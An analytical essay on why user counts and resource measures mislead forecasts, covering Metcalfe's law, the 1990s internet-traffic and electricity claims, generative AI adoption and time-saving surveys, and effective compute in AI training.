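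The two formulas also differ on how much value networks gain by merging. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives the example of two networks with 1,048,576 members each. Joining them doubles their combined value under Metcalfe's law but adds only 5% under n log n. If Metcalfe's law were right, rival networks would have had an overwhelming reason to connect, but the instant-messaging services of the time mostly stayed separate.

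Metcalfe replied that nobody, including himself, had tested the law with real numbers, and that it applied mostly to small networks near their critical size. He also pointed out that costs fall. His company's first Ethernet card sold for $5,000 in 1980, and the price was $1,000 by 1982. A similar fall would rescue the company in the example even if it gained no members, but predicting it requires a forecast of costs rather than user numbers.

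In *Metcalfe's Law*, the essayist Gwern considers the refutation poor and thinks that later data from Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent fit the law's square fairly well. Such data can't easily confirm or refute the law, because both companies improved their products and advertising as they grew. If the number of users doubles and those improvements make each user twice as valuable, total value quadruples, as Metcalfe's law predicts, even if the extra connections are worth nothing.

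### Paying for visitors

Briscoe and his co-authors believed that the gap between n² and n log n explained much of the overvaluation of internet companies, according to Converge Digest's *IEEE Spectrum Refutes Metcalfe's Law*. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton fairly objected that they had given no example of anyone pricing a network by the square of its users. Buyers and analysts often multiplied a site's visitors by a price per visitor, which makes value proportional to n. The weak point was the price, which depended on the assumption that visitors to a free site would one day bring in money.

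High user numbers often did not lead to commercial success. In 1999 the internet company Excite@Home agreed to pay about $780 million for Blue Mountain Arts, a website where millions of visitors sent one another free greeting cards. It sold the site in 2001 for $35 million and went bankrupt the same year. The Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

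Amazon had paying customers, and its sales rose from less than $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997. Its shares still lost more than 90% of their value, and someone who bought them at the peak in 1999 waited about ten years to break even. That investor was right that online shopping would grow and that Amazon would dominate it, but had paid a price that assumed both would happen much sooner.

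A comparison with mobile phones shows that user numbers were a poor measure even of current revenue. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the United States had about 150 million internet users and 97 million mobile phone subscribers at the end of 2000. Phone companies earned about $49 billion from those subscribers, or roughly $510 each, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion, or under $170 per user. Traffic would have been an even worse guide, since the internet's backbones carried at least 13 times as much data as all the mobile phones. These figures exclude online purchases, but they cover the part of the business that network companies were investing in.

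### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The Commerce Department credited its traffic figure to UUNET, one of the largest operators of internet backbones, the long-distance lines that join local networks. In a message that Mauch (2010) quotes on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko later traced the department's figure to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which had attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Coffman and Odlyzko (1999) pointed out in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that Inktomi's data ended in 1996. The news agency AP reported the claim in 1998 and attributed it to "the government".

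Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at the telephone company AT&T, put together their own estimates.

| December | Terabytes a month | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 4.4-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 3.7-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 4.3-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.2-fold |

*Traffic on American internet backbones (Coffman and Odlyzko). A terabyte is a trillion bytes. Growth is calculated from the middle of each range; doubling every year would make it 4-fold.*

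Traffic roughly doubled each year until 1994, rose about 90-fold over 1995 and 1996 (doubling about every 112 days), and then went back to doubling each year. The Commerce figure was therefore nearly right for the period it came from, but it was a mistake to assume that traffic would keep growing at that rate.

Three years contain 10.95 periods of 100 days, so traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 1,980 (2^10.95) in that time, compared with 8 (2³) if it doubles every year. Both forecasts below start from Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month for December 1997.

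| Assumption | Growth over three years | Terabytes a month in December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 1,980-fold | 4.9 to 7.9 million |
| Doubling every year | 8-fold | 20,000 to 32,000 |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate | – | 20,000 to 35,000 |

The estimates after 1994 are rough because most network companies kept their traffic figures secret. Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean any growth between 70% and 150% a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* also cites a consulting firm's estimate of 200% a year, but even that rate compounds to only 27-fold over three years.

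Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. By then, every internet user would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

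A better estimate combined the number of users with their intensity of use. In the 1999 study, Coffman and Odlyzko started from about 20 million American home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and receiving about 5,000 bits a second:

20 million × 25 hours × 3,600 seconds × 5,000 bits ≈ 9 × 10^15 bits,

or roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so they expected the total to be at least twice as large. That is close to the low end of their estimate for 1997.

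### Why people believed it

Part of the answer is that people confused capacity with traffic. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, explains that UUNET's executives mostly meant the capacity of their own network, while the press and public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, but neither seems to have noticed the mismatch.

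Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. Young (2010) reproduces Odlyzko's summary of why they kept quiet. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. The network company Genuity feared that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers to rivals. The claim also helped managers get larger budgets. At AT&T, staff had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. Many of them seemed disappointed when Odlyzko persuaded them that it only doubled, even though this meant that AT&T, whose own traffic was growing fourfold, was gaining market share.

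### Too much fibre

If traffic had really been doubling every 100 days, the country would soon have run out of optical fibre. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that a similar growth rate proved supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

On at least two links, traffic grew more slowly than capacity, although people had also believed that it would fill whatever capacity companies built. The British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States in May 1998 and announced that use of the new capacity had been brisk, but its own statistics show that traffic from the United States rose by less than a third. On a link between Switzerland and the United States, traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001 while capacity grew by 165%.

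The telecommunications crash began in 2000. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, investors realised then that the capacity already built or under construction far exceeded demand. Carriers apparently left much of the surplus fibre unused because better kinds came on the market, though some pulled the new fibre through empty ducts from the boom.

Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 even though its forecast of demand was about right. The company had laid a cable across the Atlantic and planned for demand to double each year. But rivals that mistakenly expected much faster growth built cables too, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing had underestimated how easily others could add supply, and it had also expanded heavily on land.

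### "Dig more coal"

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills applied similar reasoning to electricity in a *Forbes* article, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999). They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and related equipment, together with the factories that made them, used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within ten years. Their evidence included the claim that web traffic was doubling every three months.

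They assumed that a typical personal computer drew 1,000 watts with its accessories and spent 12 hours a week online. They put its consumption at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although 12 hours a week at 1,000 watts comes to only 624. They noted that business use was probably higher. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others replied that a computer and monitor drew about 150 watts, which would reduce the 624 kilowatt-hours to 94.

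The forecast also required remarkable growth in total electricity use. Suppose that everything else on the grid kept using the same amount, 87% of the 1999 total. For computers to take half of the new total, they would have to use another 87%, so the country would need

0.87 + 0.87 = 1.74 times as much electricity,

which means growth of 5.7% a year for ten years. Huber and Mills themselves put current growth at about 3%.

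Mills was an adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of an association of coal users, and Lovins was a well-known advocate of energy efficiency, so both had reasons to prefer their own answers. The Berkeley researchers had measurements, and their memo on Mills's full report, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by about a factor of eight. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) estimated that making and running all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, not 13%. Growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year since, even though internet use had surged and the economy was growing faster.

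By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity. NASEO, an association of state energy officials, showed this figure beside the 1999 forecast in a 2026 presentation, under the heading "We haven't been great at forecasting, historically". Huber and Mills counted more than data centres, but adding home and office computers would still have left the total far below half.

### Data centres before and after AI

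Electricity use depends on two quantities that both change quickly:

electricity = computing done / computing per unit of electricity.

In 2020 the energy researcher Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the amount of computing done by the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Computing per unit of electricity therefore grew about sixfold, or 25% a year. Someone who knew in 2010 how much computing data centres would do in 2018, but assumed constant efficiency, would have forecast about six times the actual electricity use. The same assumption would have made a forecast of American output in the 1920s from the energy supply too low.

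In *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*, Koomey thinks people overestimate computers' electricity use because they assume that anything so important to the economy must need a lot of power. Chips became more efficient, and companies also saved electricity by moving work from small server rooms, where many machines sat idle, to large data centres with better cooling. Companies could make much of the saving from that move only once.

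Electricity use then began to climb, slowly at first and then quickly as companies built data centres for AI. The Berkeley laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres had used 76 billion kilowatt-hours in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It expected them to use between 325 and 580 billion in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres had used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 billion by 2030.

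Even the top of the Berkeley range for 2028 is a smaller share of electricity than Huber and Mills thought computers already used in 1999, so this growth doesn't vindicate their forecast. But concluding from the 2010s that data centres would never need much more power was also wrong. The range for 2028 is wide because nobody knows how many AI chips companies will install or how heavily they will use them.

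### Right direction, wrong details

The Commerce Department expected people to bank, read newspapers, buy airline tickets and get their music online, and people now do all of these. Its forecasts about particular technologies and dates were less accurate. It reported that several hundred satellites would bring fast connections to the whole planet by 2002. Teledesic, the best-known company planning such a network, suspended work that year, and SpaceX began offering such a service only around 2020.

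Network engineers had similar trouble predicting what people would use. Telephone companies tried several times to sell video calls between the 1960s and the 1990s, but customers showed little interest. The designers of the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, did not consider e-mail a necessary feature, yet it became the network's most important use for two decades.

Just before the crash, David called this kind of error "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age (*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, 2000). Enthusiasts see a distant future clearly but not the obstacles immediately ahead. David thought disappointment then leads others to dismiss the technology altogether, which is also a mistake.

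Some sceptics greatly underestimated the internet. Metcalfe predicted in a 1995 column that it would collapse in 1996, and he ate a printed copy of the column in public after the prediction failed. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman criticised Metcalfe's law because most people have little to say to one another, which is much the same objection that Odlyzko and Tilly later made. But Krugman also predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

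Careful extrapolation could fail just as badly. At the end of 1994, the best data available showed traffic doubling every year. Projecting that rate forward would have given about 65 terabytes a month by the end of 1996, but actual traffic was around 1,500. The forecast for 2000 would have been about 1,000 terabytes a month, at least 19 times too low, even though traffic did double each year for most of that time.

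## Generative AI: what the number of users shows and hides

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. It has spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet did. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used it by August 2026, less than four years after the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But workers spent only 5.3% of their working hours using it, and it saved them time equal to 2.1% of all their working hours.

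### The surveys

Most of these figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. The Decoder reported that a pilot in June 2024 had 2,551 responses and the first full survey, that August, had 5,014. The economists have repeated the survey every quarter since.

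The respondents belong to a commercial panel of about 15 million people who answer questionnaires for a couple of dollars each, so they are not a random sample of the population. The economists set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, then weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) lists several checks on this method. For example, the survey's results for job tenure and working from home closely match government figures, although the economists did not select respondents by either. Its figure for ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that recruited people through randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access.

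The main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", follows the wording of a question about computers that the government asked every few years between 1984 and 2003 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*). This makes the comparison with computers unusually direct.

In the first results, 39.4% of adults under 65 used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch. The Harvard Crimson (2024) compared this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for PCs after three. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), puts AI use in late 2024 at 45% and finds that AI's lead over the PC was smaller at work than in overall use. Even so, in the tracker's latest comparison, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

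### Choosing the start date

These comparisons start from the first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT. For the PC, they start in 1981, when IBM launched its personal computer, three years before the government's first survey in 1984. But Apple and others were already selling small computers in 1977. Counting from that year, the PC would have taken seven years to reach 20% instead of three.

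AI's start date is just as debatable. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, considers starting from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That would add about two years, so AI would have taken a little over half as long as the PC to reach 44% of workers, rather than a third as long. Starting from the first language models would stretch AI's spread over several decades, but Epoch AI argues that models from before about 2020 were much less useful than today's. Before ChatGPT existed, Google had also reportedly built models of the same general type into its search engine, which had billions of users. Most of those users did not know they were using AI.

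AI probably spread faster than the PC on any reasonable choice of dates, but the claim that it spread three times as fast is much less certain.

Generative AI was also easier to adopt than the PC. A PC cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, whereas people could use ChatGPT for free in a browser, on phones, computers and internet connections that households and employers had already paid for.

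The number of paying customers was much smaller. Epoch AI cites reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, of whom 20 million, or 4%, paid for it. About 30% of Americans used it weekly at around that time. If they paid at the worldwide rate, paying customers made up

30% × 4% ≈ 1.2% of Americans.

The true figure was probably higher, since Americans are richer than the average user and some employers pay for their staff. But somebody had to buy every PC used in the 1980s, so fast adoption of a free product is weaker evidence that people value it or have changed how they work.

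### A forecast that was four times too slow

Anyone forecasting AI's spread from the history of household technologies would still have expected it to take far longer. Epoch AI used data on the share of American households that had electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies. It measured how many years each took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, fitted a trend line for each level, and extended the lines to 2022.

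| Share reached | Forecast from the trend | Weekly ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | just under 2 years |
| 30% | 10.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| 50% | 12 years | – |
| 70% | 13 years | – |

*Years from launch (Epoch AI). The trend is for American households, the ChatGPT figures for individual Americans.*

The common claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last holds in these data only for the later stages of adoption. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 years around 2000. The time to reach 10% did not fall, so the forecast of eight years was close to an average of past cases.

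Epoch AI's comparison is rough in other ways. A household counts as soon as one member has the technology, so 10% of individuals usually means more than 10% of households, and ChatGPT's real lead was probably larger. But Epoch AI estimated the number of American users from the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website, which overstates the number if Americans visit more often than other users. Neither problem is likely to explain a six-year gap.

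Choosing household technologies as the reference class would have been the larger mistake. Electricity needs wiring and microwaves have to be manufactured and delivered, while a website can add millions of users as fast as its owner can supply computing power. Epoch AI concedes that household technologies may not be the most informative comparison. But ChatGPT also reached 100 million users faster than nearly all consumer apps, which had the same advantages. It took about two months.

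### How many workers use AI?

Estimates of how many people use AI at work depend on what the survey asks. In February 2026, three surveys of Americans gave three different figures. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The quarterly series in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts generative AI adoption for work at 43.4%. Gallup found that half of employees used AI at work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, but this includes occasional users, and only 28% used it daily or several times a week.

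Counts of firms vary even more. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, while about 41% of workers were using it (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The survey's wording explains part of this gap. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a furniture maker whose staff used it to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The bureau then began asking about all business functions. Using a European survey that asks about both production and other uses, Bick and colleagues found that five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it for production.

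More than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, according to an index from the financial company Ramp described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp bases the index on companies' spending, so it leaves out employees who use free tools. Epoch AI also warns that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. When the figure was approaching 40%, Epoch AI fitted a logistic curve to Ramp's data and projected about 80% by 2028, but logistic curves fitted this early are a poor guide to where adoption will level off.

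Pew's survey provides more direct evidence about the ceiling, because Pew asked non-users about their plans. Of the roughly half of adults who did not use chatbots, 5% thought it highly likely that they would start within a year, and 16% thought it somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups started, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about ten percentage points, to 60%. But people can also begin using AI without deciding to. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, which is more than the share who said they used a chatbot.

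### From users to hours

The number of users was a poor guide to how much work people did with AI.

| Measure | First reading | April–June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% or about 44% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | – |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

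*American workers aged 18 to 64. The first two rows begin in the third quarter of 2024 and the last two in the fourth.*

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. The full series, in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, begins a quarter earlier, at 1.4%.

The growth in assisted hours has two parts, because

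share of hours assisted = share of workers using AI × share of those workers' hours that it assists.

By the second quarter of 2026, assisted hours had grown 1.54-fold (6.3/4.1), while the number of workers using AI in a given week had grown 1.39-fold (39.2/28.2). Assisted hours per user had therefore grown only 1.11-fold, from about 5.8 to 6.4 in a 40-hour week.

Even 1.11 may be slightly too high, because the series for hours begins later than the one for users. From late 2024, when 27% of workers had used AI in the previous week, the number of users grew 1.45-fold and use per user grew 1.06-fold.

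An average can hide growth in AI use among existing users, since newcomers may use it less. Suppose workers who took up AI after 2024 used it half as much as the average user did at the start. They would account for 0.8 of the 6.3 percentage points, and the original users for the other 5.5, about a third more than the 4.1 they began with. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

The level of assisted hours is also uncertain. Respondents report how many days they used AI and roughly how long they used it each day, and the economists calculate upper and lower limits from this (the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* explains the method). For late 2024, the limits were 1% and 7% of all working hours. The change from quarter to quarter is probably more reliable than the level, if people misreport their use in the same way each time.

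Respondents reported saving between 20 and 25 minutes for each assisted hour at the start, and about 21 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The saving did not clearly grow, even though the models improved greatly over this period. Perhaps people used the better models for harder tasks, or had trouble estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. The survey may also miss some of the gains, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours saved in a week, so a worker whose weekly saving rose from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times.

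In August 2026, assisted hours fell by a sixth. The tracker lists the share of workers using AI as 40.5% in one place and about 44% in another, with no indication of whether the lower figure covers any use or only use in the past week. Either way, assisted hours per user fell. If 40.5% is the weekly figure, the average user had about 5.2 assisted hours a week, fewer than in 2024.

One quarter of data is too little to establish a decline. The economists do not adjust the figures for the time of year, and hours saved also dipped in the third quarter of 2025 before rising again. But a forecaster who had assumed that use per user would keep rising would have been wrong by the next survey.

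### What can change while the number of users stays the same

A better model can reach existing users almost at once. Epoch AI studied usage on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers pay for access to many companies' models. Nearly all use of Anthropic's models there moved to the newest one within two months of its release. Google's customers switched less completely, and an older model remained the most popular after several newer ones came out. But that older model's share of Google usage still fell from 100% to less than half in about a month.

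A factory owner who wanted to go from group drive to unit drive had to buy a motor for every machine, while a software company that has built a product on an AI model can often switch to a more capable model by changing a line of code. The product's users then have a better tool, but a survey would count the same number of them.

But free users do not always get the best models. In April 2025, most ChatGPT users had access mainly to weaker models, or could use the best one only a few times. The share of users who paid was also falling.

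| Date | Paying users | All users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |

*ChatGPT users, from press reports collected by Epoch AI.*

OpenAI's total number of users grew 4.5-fold, while its number of paying users grew 3.3-fold. Anyone who valued the company by its total users, as investors once valued websites by their visitors, would have overestimated subscriber growth by more than a third.

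The amount of text that the models processed grew much faster than either. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the company's volume of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, had grown 50-fold in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown 2.5- to 3-fold, so tokens per user could have grown 17- to 20-fold. Epoch AI points out that Altman did not say whether the figure covered input, output or both, and that some of the growth could have come from longer answers. Longer answers use more tokens but are not necessarily more useful.

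Surveys from those years suggest that habits changed much less. Pew found that people reported interacting with AI about as often in 2024 as in 2022. In Gallup's polls, the share of employees who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025.

Hours of use can even fall while AI does more, because an AI agent carries out a task with many steps on its own. Suppose a programmer who spent ten hours a week working with a chatbot gives the same work to an agent, and now spends two hours a week on instructions and checking. A survey would count one user both times, but the programmer's assisted hours would fall from ten to two. Spending on tokens would be more likely to reveal the change. It isn't known whether agents contributed to the fall in August.

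A small group of heavy users also accounts for much of the benefit. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, in the summer of 2026. They found that 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month, while 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If they doubled the hours they saved and nobody else changed, the total would rise by more than half with no new users.

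These workers are also in the group that the top answer, "more than 4" hours, describes least precisely. Lazer and colleagues relied on people's own estimates too, and on volunteers from online panels, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the number of users would be a good measure of the benefits only if the benefits were spread far more evenly than they found.

### Wide but shallow use

Workers with very similar jobs differ a lot in whether they use AI. To measure this, Bick and colleagues asked respondents their occupation, then showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation from a government database. Respondents marked which tasks they did and which they regularly used AI for. The results combine nearly 14,000 responses from four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026.

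The researchers describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. Use was above 20% for two out of five individual tasks and above 70% for none.

These results leave a lot of room for AI use to grow within occupations it has already reached. Bick and colleagues think such growth is likely, because experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and people who do one task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but that further uses then take little. If so, much of the future growth could come from existing users, and the adoption rate would not measure it. But these patterns may instead arise because some people are keener on AI than others. Average use per user also rose only slightly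 up to mid-2026, and one would expect a larger rise if rapid learning were the main cause.

The same study tested forecasts based on what AI can do. Before there were good data on use, several economists had scored occupations and tasks by how suitable they seemed for AI. Depending on the score, these explained 5% to 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of rules about private data or weaker technical skills. People in jobs with more freedom tended to use it more than predicted.

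Records of chatbot conversations are not a reliable substitute for asking workers. One analysis of ChatGPT conversations classified more than 15% of them as editing documents, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where this is a listed task. Lawyers and scientists also edit when they draft contracts or write up research, but the conversation often doesn't reveal the user's job.

### From use to productivity

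Most managers had seen little effect from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

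Bick and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern across industries. In the United States, an industry where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to its earlier trend. They warn that this doesn't show that AI was the cause, and the size of the effect is a reason to take the warning seriously. In the same study, 43% of American workers used AI and the time saved came to 2.3% of all working hours. Ten percentage points more users would therefore save about

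2.3% × 10/43 ≈ 0.5% of hours.

The difference between industries is more than five times as large. AI may have benefits that workers don't notice as saved time, such as better decisions, but it is at least as likely that industries quick to adopt AI were growing faster for other reasons.

The share of a country's workers who use AI also depends partly on how its firms are managed. In Europe, 32% of workers used AI. Differences in workforce and firm characteristics, such as occupation, industry and firm size, statistically accounted for 55% of the gap with the United States. Together with differences in whether employers encouraged AI use, they accounted for nearly all of it.

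The best evidence on what happens inside firms over several years concerns an earlier kind of AI. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey American manufacturers about 2017 and 2021. They asked about systems that learn from data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as cameras that detect faulty products.

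Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in the researchers' index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after they adjusted for many other differences between plants. They then tried to isolate the effect of AI by using differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back, and estimated a loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, and the researchers do not consider it typical of firms that were already well prepared. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because a loss that large would threaten the survival of many businesses.

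Much of the early dip in Brynjolfsson's productivity J-curve is measurement error, but McElheran and colleagues found real disruption. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, partly because they abandoned management practices that had worked well, such as closely tracking production. The researchers attribute about half of the older plants' losses to abandoning these practices. The Census Bureau's summary of an earlier version, also titled *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), puts the share at about a third.

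Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, the same increase was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. But these results cover only businesses that survived. If AI helped put some of the others out of business, the average gain for all adopters was smaller. The researchers also did not know the year in which each plant adopted AI, so they could not tell how long the losses lasted.

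All of the survey data predate ChatGPT. Using a chatbot to improve a letter does not require rearranging a production line, so much of today's AI use probably causes no comparable dip in productivity. Firms that rebuild whole procedures around AI are more like the manufacturers. A count of AI users in 2021 would not have distinguished plants whose productivity was falling from plants that were already gaining.

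## AI's resources: why chips, energy and data forecast capability poorly

No company can build a capable AI model without chips, electricity and training data, and these are easier to count than the work people do with AI. But the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling fast, so anyone who forecasts AI's abilities from the supply of chips also has to forecast how efficiently companies will use them, which is much harder.

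### Effective compute

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, each chip a company already owns can do the work of two.

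Suppose physical compute grows threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 18-fold a year. After two years, a forecaster who counts chips sees a 9-fold rise (3²), while effective compute has risen 324-fold (18²).

The threefold growth is invented, but sixfold is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Its estimates ranged from 1-fold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) reports that Epoch AI had earlier estimated about threefold by measuring how much less computation models needed to predict text equally well.

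| Efficiency gain per year | Rise in effective compute over two years |
|---|---|
| 1-fold (none) | 9-fold |
| 3-fold | 81-fold |
| 6-fold | 324-fold |
| 50-fold | 22,500-fold |

*Illustrative. Physical compute grows threefold a year in every row.*

Someone who knew the future supply of chips exactly would still face a 2,500-fold difference between the first and last rows.

### Estimating efficiency from test scores

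The main difficulty in measuring AI's progress is that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy. A test that separates today's models gives older ones zero, and one that separated the older models gives today's full marks. Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took several tests link those tests together, so the scale can compare two models that never took the same one. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

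Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

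e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point in this estimate is k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds and rests on only four models from each of three families. The families gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply that algorithms became about 5, 4 and 20 times more efficient each year. The lowest value implies the largest gain because, if extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20-fold figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

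They also estimated that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year even if compute stayed fixed, a little more than half of the 0.55 units the best models actually gained. Their estimate ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world at the time. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

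In *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the announcement, backslashN (2026) says the figure covers all stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

The disclosure also matters for laws that use training compute to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. A lower threshold would also become outdated. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months.

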